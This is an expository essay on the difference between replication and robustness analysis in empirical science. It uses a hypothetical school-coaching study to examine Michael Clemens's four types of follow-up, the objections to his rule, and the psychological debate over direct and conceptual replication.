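# Replication and robustness analysis: two ways to test an empirical claim, and the dispute over what to call them

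## The ways a finding can be checked

Replication and robustness analysis are two ways of testing an empirical finding. In the loosest sense, to replicate a study is to do it again and see whether you get the same result. In a robustness analysis, the investigator changes something about how the result was produced, such as the statistical model or the choice of data, and sees whether the result still holds. Economists, psychologists, medical researchers and computer scientists run both kinds of check but disagree about what to call them. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) found that some fields use the same words in opposite senses.

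Suppose researchers in city A want to know whether a coaching programme helps schoolchildren. They coach 200 pupils, leave 200 others uncoached, and give all 400 the same test. The coached pupils score 5 points higher on average.

### The original study

The researchers care about all the pupils in city A, who make up the *population*. The 400 who took part are the *sample*. The 5-point gap is an *estimate*, calculated from the sample, of the difference that coaching would make across the whole city. Nobody can observe that difference directly. It is the *estimand*, or "what we want to estimate", as Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026) put it in *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making*. They write about medical trials, but the components they start with also apply here: a population (pupils in city A), the actions under comparison (coaching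 or no coaching) and an outcome (the score on this test).

Researchers often leave the estimand vague. Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart (2021), in *What Is Your Estimand?*, complained that social scientists tend to go straight to their data and statistical procedures. Even the coaching question is ambiguous. If a third of the coached pupils stop turning up, the effect of being given a place on the programme differs from the effect of attending it, and a study can measure the first quite well but provide little evidence about the second.

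To get from 400 test scores to one number, the researchers need a *specification*, which is the exact statistical model, including its variables, exclusions and method of estimation. Here they simply subtract the uncoached average from the coached average. A regression, which is a model that predicts the score from other variables, gives the same number if its only variable is whether a pupil was coached. The US Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Design-Based Principles of Statistical Inference* demonstrates this on a small dataset. Adding another variable to that regression, to account for something else about the pupils, creates a new specification.

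A different 400 pupils would have produced a different gap. *Inference*, a chapter of the textbook *Experimentology*, asks the reader to imagine running the same experiment thousands of times, with a new sample each time, and plotting all the estimates. These estimates form the *sampling distribution*, and its standard deviation is the *standard error*. A formula gives a good approximation of the standard error from a single study. Individual scores in the coaching study have a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 25 points, so the standard error of the gap is √(25²/200 + 25²/200) = 2.5 points. With 9 pupils in each group, the size of the chapter's toy experiment, it would be nearly 12.

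The standard error describes only precision. The National Academies' volume illustrates this with an archer whose arrows land close together but far from the bull's-eye. If a teacher had leaked the questions to the coached pupils, the standard error would still be about 2.5, but the estimate would be badly wrong.

With samples this large, the sampling distribution is close to a bell curve, and about 95% of unbiased estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true effect. The *95% confidence interval* therefore extends 1.96 × 2.5 points either side of 5, from 0.1 to 9.9. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that 95% of intervals built this way will contain the true effect if the assumptions hold, while any single interval either contains it or does not.

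The last concept is *statistical significance*, which depends on the P value. Here the P value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap of 5 points or more, in either direction, if coaching did nothing and every other assumption behind the calculation were correct. It is about 4.6%. By a convention that goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher, a result is statistically significant if its P value is 0.05 or lower, so the coaching result barely qualifies. In a study of this size, a gap of 4.9 points would also qualify, but a gap of 4.8 would not. Greenland and colleagues think that sorting results into two categories this way is usually unnecessary and often harmful. The *ASA President’s Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability* holds that significance tests are important tools if researchers apply and interpret them properly. That condition matters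 when someone checks the coaching result and gets a P value above 0.05.

### Five follow-ups

The National Academies' volume lists four questions to ask of any result: whether there is enough detail to check it, whether the data and analysis support it, whether it appears again in the same setting, and whether it appears in a broader set of settings. Five follow-ups to the coaching study cover these questions. The first four have plain descriptive labels to avoid the disputed terms for now.

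| Follow-up | Held fixed | Changed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Rerun | Pupils, scores, specification as the researchers described it | One faulty line of code | 4 |
| (b) Repeat study | City, coaching, test, specification | The pupils: 400 new ones | 2 |
| (c) Reanalysis | Pupils and their test scores | The specification, which now includes earlier scores | 3 |
| (d) Extension | Coaching, test, specification | The city, and with it the population | 0 |
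| (e) New test | City, coaching, the skill in question | The pupils and the test | On a different scale |

**Rerun.** A rerun repeats the same analysis on the same data. Suppose another researcher obtains the files and discovers that the code gave 20 of the 200 coached pupils 10 marks too many. This error had raised the coached average by one point, so the gap falls from 5 to 4. Sampling luck can't explain the difference, since the pupils and their answers are the same, so either the original team or the person checking made a mistake. The correction looks small, but a gap of 4 has a P value of about 0.11, so the finding is no longer statistically significant.

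Mismatches of this sort are common. *Replication*, another chapter of *Experimentology*, describes how Hardwicke and colleagues tried to recover particular published numbers from 60 psychology articles with reusable data. They fully succeeded on their own for about a third of the articles, and the share rose to 62% after the original authors helped. The remaining mismatches did not seriously undermine the articles' conclusions. Each article took five to ten hours, far less time than recruiting new participants. For that reason, *Understanding Replications and Reproductions*, a guide from FORRT, a network that promotes open research, recommends rerunning the analysis before collecting new data.

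A **repeat study** uses the same methods on a new sample from the same population. A second team coaches 200 new pupils in city A, leaves another 200 uncoached, and finds a gap of 2 points, with an interval from −2.9 to 6.9. The first result was significant and this one is not, so a headline writer would report that the programme failed its second trial.

The two estimates don't differ enough to support the headline. Each has a standard error of 2.5, so the difference between them has a standard error of about 3.5, and the observed difference is only 3. Chance often produces a difference that large. Pooling the two studies gives a gap of 3.5 points, with an interval from just above 0 to just under 7, which is again barely statistically significant.

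When two good studies test a real effect, often only one will reach statistical significance. If coaching truly adds 5 points, a study of this size has only about a 52% chance of reaching significance (its *power*). Two such studies would both reach significance about 27% of the time, and only one would about half the time. Larger studies have more power, but Greenland and colleagues calculate that even at 80% power, there is about a one in three chance that only one of the two will reach significance. They also calculate that a first study's 95% interval will contain the estimate from an equally precise second study 83% of the time, assuming both are unbiased.

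Most researchers expect more agreement than this. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies, with more than 15,000 participants, of how students, scientists and clinicians read statistics. Recurring errors included believing that a significant result will probably be significant again in a repeat study, and that 95% of future estimates will fall inside the first study's confidence interval. More senior participants did not reliably make fewer errors.

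The second number is also likely to be smaller, because significant results tend to overstate the true effect. Suppose that coaching really adds 2 points. About one in eight studies of this size would still reach significance, but a positive result would have to be at least 4.9 points to do so. Those significant positive results would average about 6 points, three times the true effect. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) describes this exaggeration, which is worst when power is low. Below 50% power, confidence intervals around significant results also miss the true effect more often than their stated confidence level implies. The exaggeration is smaller in studies with higher power, but it doesn't disappear. In a calculation in *Can the Replication Rate Tell Us About Publication Bias?* (2022), where the true effect is 2.5 standard errors, the significant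 original estimates average 2.99 standard errors and the repeats average 2.50.

This can do damage when researchers plan a second study around the first one's result. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) gives the example of a drug that appears to cut the rate of some bad outcome by 35% when the true figure is 8%. The researchers calculate that 500 patients will be enough to confirm a 35% reduction, but that is far too few to detect an 8% reduction. The trial detects no effect, and everyone concludes that the original finding was false, although the drug's effect has not changed.

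All of this assumes that the second team drew on the same population, and deciding whether it did takes some judgement. FORRT gives the example of an experiment that one team runs in winter and another repeats in summer. The season hardly matters if the experiment is about colour perception, but it matters a lot if it is about which tea people prefer. Similarly, if city A rewrote its curriculum between the two coaching studies, its pupils may no longer count as the same population.

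**Reanalysis.** A reanalysis applies a different analysis to the same data. Someone notices that the coached pupils were already 4 points ahead on a test from the year before. Among these pupils, each point of head start goes with about half a point on the later test, so the head start accounts for 2 points of the 5-point gap. Adding the earlier scores to the regression corrects for this and leaves a gap of 3 points.

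Both estimates use the same 400 pupils, and neither need contain an arithmetical mistake, so the whole difference comes from the specification. How to interpret that difference depends on how the pupils came to receive coaching. If the researchers assigned coaching at random, the coached pupils' head start was luck, and the 5 and the 3 are both reasonable estimates of the same estimand, though the 3 is usually more precise. If keen parents signed their children up, the original 5 mixed the effect of coaching with the effect of having keen parents, and the original specification was a poor choice for the researchers' question.

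Other choices in the analysis would produce different numbers. For instance, a reanalyst might leave out the coached pupils who missed most of their sessions. Hernán and colleagues warn against doing the equivalent in medical trials, because people who stick with a treatment tend to differ from those who give it up.

An **extension** applies the original analysis to a different population, place or period. For example, a team takes the coaching programme to city B and finds no gap. The two cities come from the economist Michael Clemens, whose paper *The Meaning of Failed Replications* (2015) contrasts a new sample from city A with data from city B.

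In Hernán and colleagues' terms, the population has changed, so the estimand has too. Perhaps most families in city B already pay for private tutors, so coaching adds nothing. Coaching could then raise scores by 5 points in one city and not at all in the other, and both teams would be correct. Or coaching may work equally well in both cities. If it does, and the city B team also tested 400 pupils, chance alone would produce a difference of 5 points or more between the two results about 16% of the time.

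**New test.** The last team stays in city A, recruits new pupils and coaches them the same way, but measures the skill with a different test, perhaps spoken problems instead of written ones. Psychologists often call this a *conceptual replication*, a test of the same hypothesis with deliberately different procedures.

Points on different tests aren't equivalent, so the team needs a common scale. *Estimation* (also from *Experimentology*) explains the usual one, which divides the gap by the standard deviation of the scores. The original result becomes 5/25, or 0.2 standard deviations. A common scale can't establish that the two tests measure the same skill. If the new test shows no gain, coaching may have taught pupils the format of the first test and little else, or the new test may be too crude to detect a real improvement. FORRT describes a project by Landy and colleagues in which separate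 groups of researchers tested identical hypotheses with their own study designs. The groups reached different and sometimes opposite conclusions, although the theories under test gave no reason for the choice of design to matter.

*Replication* has a grid that sorts follow-ups by whether the data and the analysis are the same. But the grid puts new pupils in city A in the same box as pupils in city B, and a zero in city B is much easier to reconcile with the original 5 than a reliable zero in city A would be. Lumping different checks together is also unfair to the original researchers, who may not know what they are accused of. Clemens complains that in economics, when a follow-up gets a different answer, the word for what happened can cover anything from an ordinary disagreement over methods to incompetence or fraud. So which of the five follow-ups, if it disagrees with the original study,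 shows that the original was wrong?

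## Clemens's rule for separating replication from robustness

Clemens counts only the rerun and the repeat study as replications and puts the other three under robustness. In his rule, a follow-up is a replication if it should give, in expectation, exactly the same number as the original. "In expectation" means on average over many repetitions, so a single follow-up can miss the number by chance and still be a replication.

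If a hundred teams each coached a fresh sample of pupils in city A and analysed the scores in the same way, without mistakes, the average of their estimates would be close to the effect of coaching in city A. A hundred teams in city B, or a hundred in city A using another specification, could easily get a different average. A different answer in either case therefore doesn't show that the original team mismeasured anything.

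The comparison has to be between the numerical estimates. A loss of significance or a change of sign isn't enough, because anyone with enough patience can find a subset of the data, or a regression, that has that effect on almost any result. Clemens argues that if this counted as failure, every study would fail and the word "failure" would stop being useful.

### Four types of follow-up

| Type | Group | Specification | Population | Sample | Coaching follow-up |
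|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Replication | Same | Same | Same | (a) Rerun with corrected code |
| Reproduction | Replication | Same | Same | New | (b) 400 new pupils in city A |
| Reanalysis | Robustness | Different | Same | Same or new | (c) Earlier scores added |
| Extension | Robustness | Same | Different | New | (d) City B |

Follow-up (e), the new test, has no row of its own. It belongs with robustness because it measures something different from the original. Clemens approvingly quotes the psychologist Chris Chambers, who wants his colleagues to stop calling conceptual replications any kind of replication.

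Some of the types are wider than their names suggest. Verification includes measuring the same people again, for instance by having the same students resit the same exam. Reanalysis includes recoding a variable or calculating the standard errors another way. Extension includes going back to the same people much later. It also includes dropping unusual observations, because a truncated sample no longer represents the original population. Leaving the no-shows out of the coaching data would therefore be an extension, even though all the data still came from city A.

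"The same specification" means the one the authors described in their paper, which may not be the one their code ran. In the coaching rerun, the researchers said they compared the average scores of two groups, but their code gave 20 pupils extra marks. A critic who removes those marks is running the published specification for the first time, so the correction is a verification, and the fall from 5 points to 4 is a failed replication. If "same" referred to the code, fixing a bug would count as changing the specification, and a coding error could never make a study fail to replicate.

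Clemens illustrates the rule with a dispute over whether legalised abortion reduced crime in the United States. The specifications described in John Donohue and Steven Levitt's 2001 paper differed from those in their code. Christopher Foote and Christopher Goetz documented the mismatch, so their critique was a replication test. Ted Joyce criticised the same paper using a different strategy for identifying the effect, so his critique was a robustness test.

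Clemens models his rule on natural science. In 1989 Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at low temperature using palladium and heavy water. Other researchers took the same steps with their own palladium and heavy water and got different results, which everyone recognises as a failure to replicate. If they had used rhodium instead of palladium, it would have been a different experiment. In much of economics, Clemens says, the code corresponds to the steps and the dataset to the palladium.

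Under Clemens's rule, a critic who announces a failed replication has to show that the new estimate should have matched the old one. A critic who can't show this should say instead that the result was not robust to a specific change, such as an added variable or another country. Clemens made this burden of proof more prominent between versions of his paper. In the abstract of the 2015 working paper, he proposes "an unambiguous definition of replication". In the abstract of the version published in 2017, he describes a conservative standard under which researchers must prove that their follow-up study should have obtained identical results.

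Clemens applies this burden of proof to a trial in an African district that finds a large effect. Fifteen years later, other researchers try the same intervention in the same place on new people and find no effect. If the trial gave out mobile phones, the second study is an extension, because mobile communications in Africa have changed so much. If it gave out a vitamin supplement, the second study might be a replication, but only if the critics can show that the factors shaping the vitamin's effect change very slowly.

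### Why he wants two words

Clemens wants a strict rule because readers judge the original authors differently depending on which kind of test a paper fails. He argues that a failed replication test means somebody did something indisputably wrong, either in the original work or in the follow-up, whereas a failed robustness test means the authors made a choice that competent researchers could reasonably defend or dispute. Economists use "failed replication" for both, so authors who merely made a debatable choice attract suspicion of mistakes or fraud.

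There is plenty of evidence that the phrase hurts researchers. When a critic found errors in an earlier paper, Levitt called the oversight "unacceptable" and a source of "tremendous personal embarrassment". The American Political Science Association includes its replication policy in its guide to professional ethics.

One result is that authors become defensive about disagreements that could have been friendly. Edward Miguel and Shanker Satyanath opened a reply to the economist Antonio Ciccone by saying that his paper was not a replication critique. Stefan Dercon and colleagues protested about the harm to their reputations when someone classified their study of Ethiopian villages as impossible to replicate, since they didn't think the new results were materially different. Angus Deaton warned that false claims of failed replication would make researchers less willing to share data.

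The other result is that critics have a reason to look for problems. Katherine Casey and colleagues showed that plausible changes to their regressions could have produced almost any result from their own trial, had they not committed to an analysis plan beforehand. A critic has no such constraint and can use a weaker version of the original test. Suppose someone splits the coaching study into boys and girls, with 100 coached and 100 uncoached pupils in each half, and the gap is 5 points in both. The standard error in each half is about 3.5 instead of 2.5, so neither gap is significant. The critic could then report that the effect disappears in both groups.

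Clemens gives an example of a dispute that went well. In 2005, Emily Oster argued that hepatitis B could help explain why some Asian countries have so many more men than women. Her main critics disagreed with her choices and brought new data, but none of them used the word "replication". In the end she refuted her own result and won wide praise for it. One case can't show that the vocabulary made the difference, though, because Oster's willingness to change her mind might have been enough.

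Clemens wants professional associations to settle the usage by formally adopting his rule. For example, the American Economic Association could give replication tests and robustness tests separate codes in its system for classifying economics papers.

### The rule applied to 34 critiques

Clemens then sorts 34 well-known critiques in economics and political science. Twelve (35%) are replication tests. Of the remaining 22, 59% are reanalyses, 27% are extensions, and 14% are both. All 34 would count as replications under the broader definitions that many economists and journals use. He picked the critiques himself, so the percentages describe famous disputes and not economics as a whole.

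Clemens's rule puts two critiques of the same paper in different categories. In 2010 Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that economic growth is much lower in countries whose public debt exceeds 90% of annual output. They put average growth above that level at −0.1% a year for advanced economies since the Second World War. Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin found coding errors, including a spreadsheet formula that left out five countries, and calculated that the average should be 2.2%. Clemens classes this as a replication test, specifically a verification. Balázs Égert of the OECD challenged the same finding with other statistical methods and other measures of debt, which makes his paper a robustness test.

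The split is less clean than it looks, because Herndon and colleagues did more than correct a spreadsheet formula. They also objected to the years that Reinhart and Rogoff had excluded and to how they had weighted countries. The formula error alone moved the average by only about 0.3 percentage points, and most of the remaining change came from the exclusions and weights. Clemens notes that the critique also contains reanalysis, but he still lists it in the replication column. A reader who relied on that label might think the spreadsheet mistake accounted for the whole change from a striking result to an ordinary one.

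The deworming dispute avoids this problem because the critics published their work in two parts. Miguel and Michael Kremer had reported in 2004 that treating Kenyan schoolchildren for intestinal worms raised school attendance, including among untreated children nearby. Alexander Aiken and colleagues reexamined the data ten years later. In the first part, which they called a "pure replication", they identified coding errors, including code that counted only the twelve nearest schools when measuring how far the benefits had spread. Clemens classes this part as a replication test and notes that the original team disputed whether the errors mattered to the findings. He classes the second part, which used different subsets of the data and new specifications, as a reanalysis. Miguel, Kremer and Joan Hamory Hicks answered each part separately.

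Economists still called the episode the "worm wars". *Which tests not witch hunts* (Brown and Wood, 2018) cites a report that several independent scholars suspected the critics' assumptions, more than any scientific justification, had overturned the results. If they were right, the dispute was mostly about the reanalysis, and calling it a reanalysis hadn't prevented hostility.

Some of the classifications in Clemens's 2015 working paper are questionable. He describes two critiques in identical words, as using a "different dataset by recoding key regressor" (a regressor is a variable used to predict the outcome), but he classes David Albouy's critique of a famous paper on colonial institutions as an extension and the critique by Vegard Iversen and colleagues as a reanalysis. By his own definitions, recoding an existing dataset is reanalysis. He calls Égert's paper "reanalysis and extension"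 in the text but only reanalysis in the table. He classes William Bowser's study of the Ethiopian villages as an extension because it draws on a new survey round, but Brown and Wood describe it as testing one of the original assumptions and then using an estimation technique that didn't need it, which sounds like reanalysis. None of these cases crosses the line between replication and robustness, so the 35% figure stands. They do suggest that even Clemens, who invented the four types, found them harder to apply than they appear in the table.

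### Failed replications in which nobody did anything wrong

Clemens's table lists random chance, error and fraud as things that could make a replication disagree with the original. The argument for having two words leaves out chance. In that argument, a failed replication means that something was indisputably wrong, at best a measurement error or an honest oversight.

If a repeat study counts as a replication, chance can still explain a different result. The second team in city A found a gap of 2 points where the first had found 5, and both teams may have worked without error. The difference between the studies would be statistically significant only if the second gap were below −1.9 or above 11.9, and even then, one in twenty pairs of flawless studies would differ that much. Clemens defines a replication by the average result of many follow-up studies, but a critic usually has only one.

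Selection makes this worse, because journals prefer significant results, which tend to be exaggerated. The rule that a replication gives the same estimate in expectation holds for the two studies as designed, but not once someone has picked the original because its result was large.

Clemens's argument fits verification much better than reproduction, and nearly all his evidence comes from verification. His notes on the 12 replication tests describe faults in code, datasets or calculations, and none describes a new sample from the same population. Levitt was embarrassed by errors of programming and classification. Sukhtankar searched more systematically in *Replications in Development Economics*, looking for follow-ups to 1,138 empirical papers that ten leading economics journals published between 2000 and 2015. He found them for 71 papers. Using the four types, he counted reanalysis in 77.5%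 of these cases, extension in 36.6%, verification in 32.4% and reproduction in none (a follow-up can be more than one type).

A verification can fail even when the original authors were not careless. Clemens points out that two software packages can give very different results for supposedly the same calculation. In one of his 12 cases, the original authors had used a government dataset that already contained the error. The critic may also have made the mistake. And if verification means having the same pupils resit the exam, the results can differ by chance, since pupils have good and bad days. This leaves a narrower claim, that if someone runs the published analysis on the original files and gets a materially different number, there is a mistake somewhere, though it takes more work to find out whose.

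The rule depends partly on how one interprets "materially." Iversen and Richard Palmer-Jones found things to correct in a study of cable television and women's status in India, but Clemens judged the corrections immaterial and classified the critique as reanalysis. In the deworming case, the two sides disagreed about materiality. The coaching correction is also hard to classify, because it is small but removes the finding's statistical significance.

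### Errors that the rule treats as matters of opinion

The claim that failing a robustness test exposes only a debatable choice also has problems. Suppose keen parents signed their children up for coaching, and the researchers compared the average scores of coached and uncoached children and said so in their paper. Their code does what they described, so the study passes verification. A new sample from city A would probably show a similar gap, so the study would pass reproduction too. But the gap combines the effect of coaching with the effect of having keen parents. Under the rule, a critic who controls for earlier test scores has changed the specification and can say only that the result is "not robust to reanalysis", though most statisticians would call the original analysis wrong for the question.

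Standard errors raise the same difficulty. Suppose the programme taught its pupils in ten classes of 20, each with its own tutor. Pupils who share a good tutor tend to do well together, so the study contains less independent information than 200 separate pupils would give. A formula that ignores this will usually give too small a standard error. Using such a formula is a clear mistake in many designs, but Clemens lists a new method of calculating standard errors as a reanalysis. That also fits poorly with his main criterion, since changing the standard error doesn't change the estimate.

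Clemens says that a replication critique must prove that the authors indisputably should not have made a certain choice. By that standard alone, a proven error of method could count as a failed replication. But his table puts every changed specification under robustness, however bad the original one was. He therefore has two dividing lines, one based on what the critic changed and one based on whether the authors were clearly at fault. Both give the same answer for bugs, but they give different answers when authors accurately describe a bad method.

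Because the rule relies on what the paper says, the same critique can count as a replication test or a reanalysis depending on how the paper describes its methods. Foote and Goetz ran a replication test because Donohue and Levitt had described one set of regressions and run another. If the paper had described the code accurately, the same regressions, with the same results, would have been a reanalysis. This is odd but makes some sense, since a false description is itself a fault. However, it also means that the less a paper says about its methods, the harder it is to show that it fails to replicate.

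It is also not always clear which failures are indisputable, and the original authors disputed three of the 12 that Clemens lists. In one case, Michael Ash and Dean Robinson alleged a coding error in a study by Deaton and Darren Lubotsky, who answered that they had run exactly the regressions they described and that their critics were challenging a choice. Clemens uses the episode to show how authors suffer when readers confuse replication with robustness, yet he keeps the critique in the replication column, with the note "alleged coding error". An accusation can therefore be enough to put a critique in that column, and the accusation carries the stigma that Clemens wanted to limit.

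### When the criteria give different answers

Suppose the researchers assigned coaching by lottery. Random assignment makes the coached and uncoached pupils alike on average, in earlier scores and everything else. Over many lotteries, the simple difference in averages therefore centres on the true effect, and so does the regression with earlier scores, apart from a small bias that shrinks as the sample grows. If coaching adds 5 points, both methods will average about 5. Clemens classes any change in the set of variables as a reanalysis and sees no reason for a reanalysis to give the same result in expectation, but random assignment provides one here.

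In a single trial the two methods can still give different results, as with the 5 and the 3 in the coaching data, but the difference is then due to chance, as it is supposed to be in a replication. So this follow-up is a robustness test according to the specification column of the table, but roughly a replication by the test of whether it should give the same number.

The conflict arises because Clemens says both that a replication draws on the same *sampling distribution* as the original and that it should give the same number *in expectation*, as if these were one condition. The expectation is the centre of the sampling distribution, which also has a spread. Adding earlier scores narrows the spread without moving the centre. In the coaching study, if the earlier scores varied as much as the later ones, the standard error would fall from 2.5 points to about 2.2.

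A larger repeat study does the same thing. With 800 pupils in each group, the standard error would be 1.25. Taken literally, the requirement of an identical sampling distribution would exclude this study, yet Clemens says that reproduction can remedy low power, and the usual remedy is a bigger sample. He must therefore mean that the centre of the distribution stays the same. On that reading, adding a variable measured before pupils were selected for coaching is a replication if a fair lottery selected them, but may not be one if their parents chose. Classifying the change therefore requires knowing how pupils came to receive coaching, as well as what the critic changed.

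The vitamin trial shows a different weakness in the rule. To classify the second study as a replication, a critic has to show that the conditions that shape the vitamin's effect have hardly changed in 15 years. But researchers often don't know what those conditions are, and failing to find the effect again is one of the ways they learn them. Diets in the district may have improved so that children no longer lack the vitamin, or the first trial may have been a fluke. The original authors will tend to favor the first explanation and the critics the second. Since the critics bear the burden of proof, an unresolved case is classified as an extension, and the original finding doesn't count as having failed to replicate. This is fair to authors whose results were correct at the time, but it also protects those whose results were never true.

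Clemens is stricter still about place. He says that a second trial in any different location is certainly an extension. This rule fits poorly with cold fusion, where the informative attempts to repeat the experiment came from other laboratories. Location presumably matters for a trial in villages but not for the behaviour of palladium, and plenty of research on people falls somewhere between the two. An experiment on colour perception, for example, probably doesn't depend much on which city it takes place in. If every change of city made a study an extension, most psychologists who repeat each other's experiments would be unable to report a failed replication.

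### The case for a broader word

Daniel Hamermesh, a labour economist, took nearly the opposite view of what replication is for. In 1997 he wrote that taking exactly the same data to see whether an author had made a mistake was "not a useful activity in the social sciences". He thought good replicators would first duplicate the original result and then go far beyond it, using other methods and specifications and data from outside the original period. That same year, Thomas Kniesner called the best replication study "a broad parameter robustness check". Ten years later Hamermesh sorted replications into pure, statistical and scientific kinds, and the scientific kind covers much of what Clemens would exclude.

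Clemens replies that economics has changed. When economists mostly interpreted public statistics, repeating somebody's arithmetic looked pointless. Now most empirical papers depend on long programs applied to large datasets, and the published article summarizes work that readers can't see. Errors in that work are common enough to be worth looking for. *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (Brodeur, Mikola and Cook, 2024) reported coding errors in about a quarter of 110 papers from leading journals. Hamermesh was too quick to dismiss duplication, but his other point still holds, because a correct program can carry out a poor analysis.

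Duvendack, Palmer-Jones and Reed (2017), in *What Is Meant by “Replication” and Why Does It Encounter Resistance*, develop that side of the argument. They count as a replication any study whose main purpose is to determine the validity of previously published results, and they find 188 in the top 50 economics journals since the late 1960s. Their reasons for wanting more include coding errors, fraud and p-hacking, the practice of trying analyses until one gives a significant result. Rerunning the code can't detect p-hacking, because the code does exactly what the paper describes. A critic has to try other reasonable specifications and see whether the result depends on the published one.

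Casey and colleagues could have got nearly any result by changing their regressions. Clemens takes this, one of his best pieces of evidence, as a warning about critics, but it applies equally to original authors who didn't plan their analysis in advance. They can search for a specification that produces a result, just as a critic can search for one that breaks it. Putting the burden of proof on critics is reasonable if authors choose their specifications without regard to the results. If authors have searched for significance, it gives fragile findings an undeserved advantage.

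*Replication Talk Costs Lives* (2015), a direct reply to the working paper, rejects its core argument that economists should distinguish replication from robustness testing. The reply's subtitle asks why economists are so concerned about the reputational effects of replications, a fair question about a scheme whose main purpose is to protect reputations. A ministry deciding whether to pay for coaching in every school wants to know whether coaching works. If the finding does not hold up under a sensible reanalysis, it matters little to the ministry whether the original researchers were careless or made a defensible choice that turned out badly. The researchers care a great deal about that distinction, and Clemens could answer that the ministry depends on them too, because researchers who expect to be humiliated will stop sharing their data.

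It is hard to tell whether different terms would make original authors less defensive. IZA, the institute that issued the 2015 working paper, describes grievances on both sides in its summary of the proposal, *A new definition for replications in social science*. The original authors, usually the more senior, complain of "gotcha" studies. The usually junior critics complain of intimidation that deters people from checking results. Brown and Wood, who ran a programme that paid for replications in development research, cite three hostile responses from original authors. In two of these cases the follow-up had supported the original results, so an ambiguous verdict does not explain the hostility.

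Journals also give critics a reason to look for failures. Brown and Wood cite survey evidence that economics editors are more likely to publish a replication that overturns a result than one that confirms it, and Sukhtankar found only one published follow-up in his sample that fully confirmed the original. Critics who want to publish will still have that incentive, and "not robust" may work nearly as well in a title as "fails to replicate".

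Others have therefore tried to change how critics work. Brown and Wood name their checks after the issue each one examines, such as measurement or estimation, because labels that imply a verdict, like "robust", can provoke a dispute. They also give critics a list of standard tests to consider before starting. Ankel-Peters, an economist at the RWI research institute in Germany, and his co-authors go further in their protocol, encouraging critics to specify their robustness tests before running any of them. This directly addresses the search for a specification that breaks the result, and it works whether or not people agree on what to call the exercise.

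Economists have adopted Clemens's four types more readily than his restriction on the word "replication". Sukhtankar used the types to classify all 71 of his cases and counted every one as a replication, including those that are robustness tests under Clemens's rule.

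## Repeating a study with new data

Clemens counts a repeat study as a replication because it should give the original number on average. That assumes the second team has repeated the study exactly, which nobody can do. A team that coaches 400 new pupils in city A will also have new tutors, a different school year and perhaps a different textbook. Economists have seldom had to worry about this, since Sukhtankar found no repeat studies in his sample. Psychologists have repeated many of one another's experiments, often in large joint projects, and they disagree about how much a new study can differ from the original and still test the same claim.

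### Direct and conceptual replication

Psychologists usually divide replications into conceptual ones, like the new test in city A, and *direct* ones, in which researchers follow the original study closely to see whether its result comes up again. Schmidt (2009), in *Shall we really do it again?*, based the division on a replication's purpose. He listed five: ruling out luck in the sample, ruling out artefacts (results caused by a flaw in the design or equipment), catching fraud, seeing whether the result holds in another population, and testing the underlying hypothesis. He called a study conceptual only if it serves the last purpose alone.

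Each purpose calls for a different change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reproducibility of Scientific Results*, Schmidt sorted the features of an experiment into four classes: what researchers tell the participants, the context, how they recruit participants, and how they measure the outcome. To find out whether the coaching result was luck, the second team should recruit new pupils and keep everything else the same. To find out whether leaked questions produced it, they should change the test and the setting. To check the idea behind the programme, they should change the instructions, the setting and the test, but recruit pupils in the same way.

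Some of the resulting classifications are odd. The study in City B counts as a direct replication, although Clemens calls it an extension. A team that switches to spoken problems is doing a direct replication if it suspects the written test was faulty and a conceptual one if it wants to test the hypothesis, even if the study would be identical either way. Schmidt acknowledged that in practice the two kinds lie on a continuum.

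In *Making Replication Mainstream*, Zwaan, Etz and colleagues (2017) classify replications by theory instead of purpose. They define a direct replication as one that recreates the elements researchers currently believe are necessary for the effect. When an experiment that worked on students in Michigan is repeated in Japan, the new study is direct if nobody has a reason to expect a different result there and conceptual if somebody does. On this view, the coaching study in city B changed from direct to conceptual when someone thought of the private tutors as a reason to expect a different result.

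Chris Chambers, whom Clemens quotes, explained his objections to conceptual replication on his blog, neurochambers (2012), after another team repeated a study by the Yale psychologist John Bargh and did not get the same result. Bargh and others said researchers had replicated the finding many times, while their opponents said nobody ever had. They disagreed because Bargh's side was counting studies that used different methods.

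Chambers points out that a conceptual replication works only if both methods measure the same thing, which researchers tend to assume without evidence. Suppose Smith finds an effect, Jones finds something similar by another method, and everyone agrees that Jones has replicated Smith's finding. Then Brown shows that Smith and Jones were measuring different things. Smith's finding has gone from replicated to unreplicated, although nobody has repeated Smith's experiment.

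Chambers's most damaging objection is that conceptual replication is biased in favour of the original finding. If coached pupils do better on the spoken problems, the researchers will say they have conceptually replicated the coaching result. If the pupils do no better, people will blame the spoken problems. The study can therefore support the finding but can hardly count against it. Chambers also thinks that conceptual replications crowd out close repeats, which might have exposed the fraud of the psychologist Diederik Stapel years earlier. He wants researchers to test ideas with varied methods but not to call this replication, writing that "only experiments can be replicated, not concepts."

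Defenders of conceptual replication start from the way scientists word their claims. The coaching team would probably announce that coaching raises pupils' scores, without adding "on this test, with these tutors, in this city". Leaving out those limits implies that the result holds more widely, so another team is entitled to try it with a different test. This also partly answers Chambers's complaint about bias, because authors who make such a broad claim can't fairly excuse a failed replication by citing a limit they never mentioned. But few scientists mean such broad wording literally. The coaching team wouldn't have meant to include adults, or children who don't speak the language of the test.

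A different design also has a practical advantage, because it might avoid flaws that a close repeat would copy. A close repeat of the coaching study, for example, would carry over any bias from keen parents. Holzmeister, Camerer and colleagues (2026), in *From Replication Rates to Replication Evidence*, note that most large replication projects copy the original designs, so copied flaws may make their estimates too high.

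### Replication as a commitment

Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, define a replication as a study for which every possible result would count as evidence about an earlier claim. A matching result has to raise confidence in the claim, and a conflicting result has to lower it. The study doesn't have to copy the original procedure. A team repeating an American study in the Philippines may have to translate the questions, and nobody can restage an earthquake or an election. Calling a study a replication is therefore a "theoretical commitment" to the view that the differences between the two studies don't matter to the claim, and to taking the result seriously whichever way it goes.

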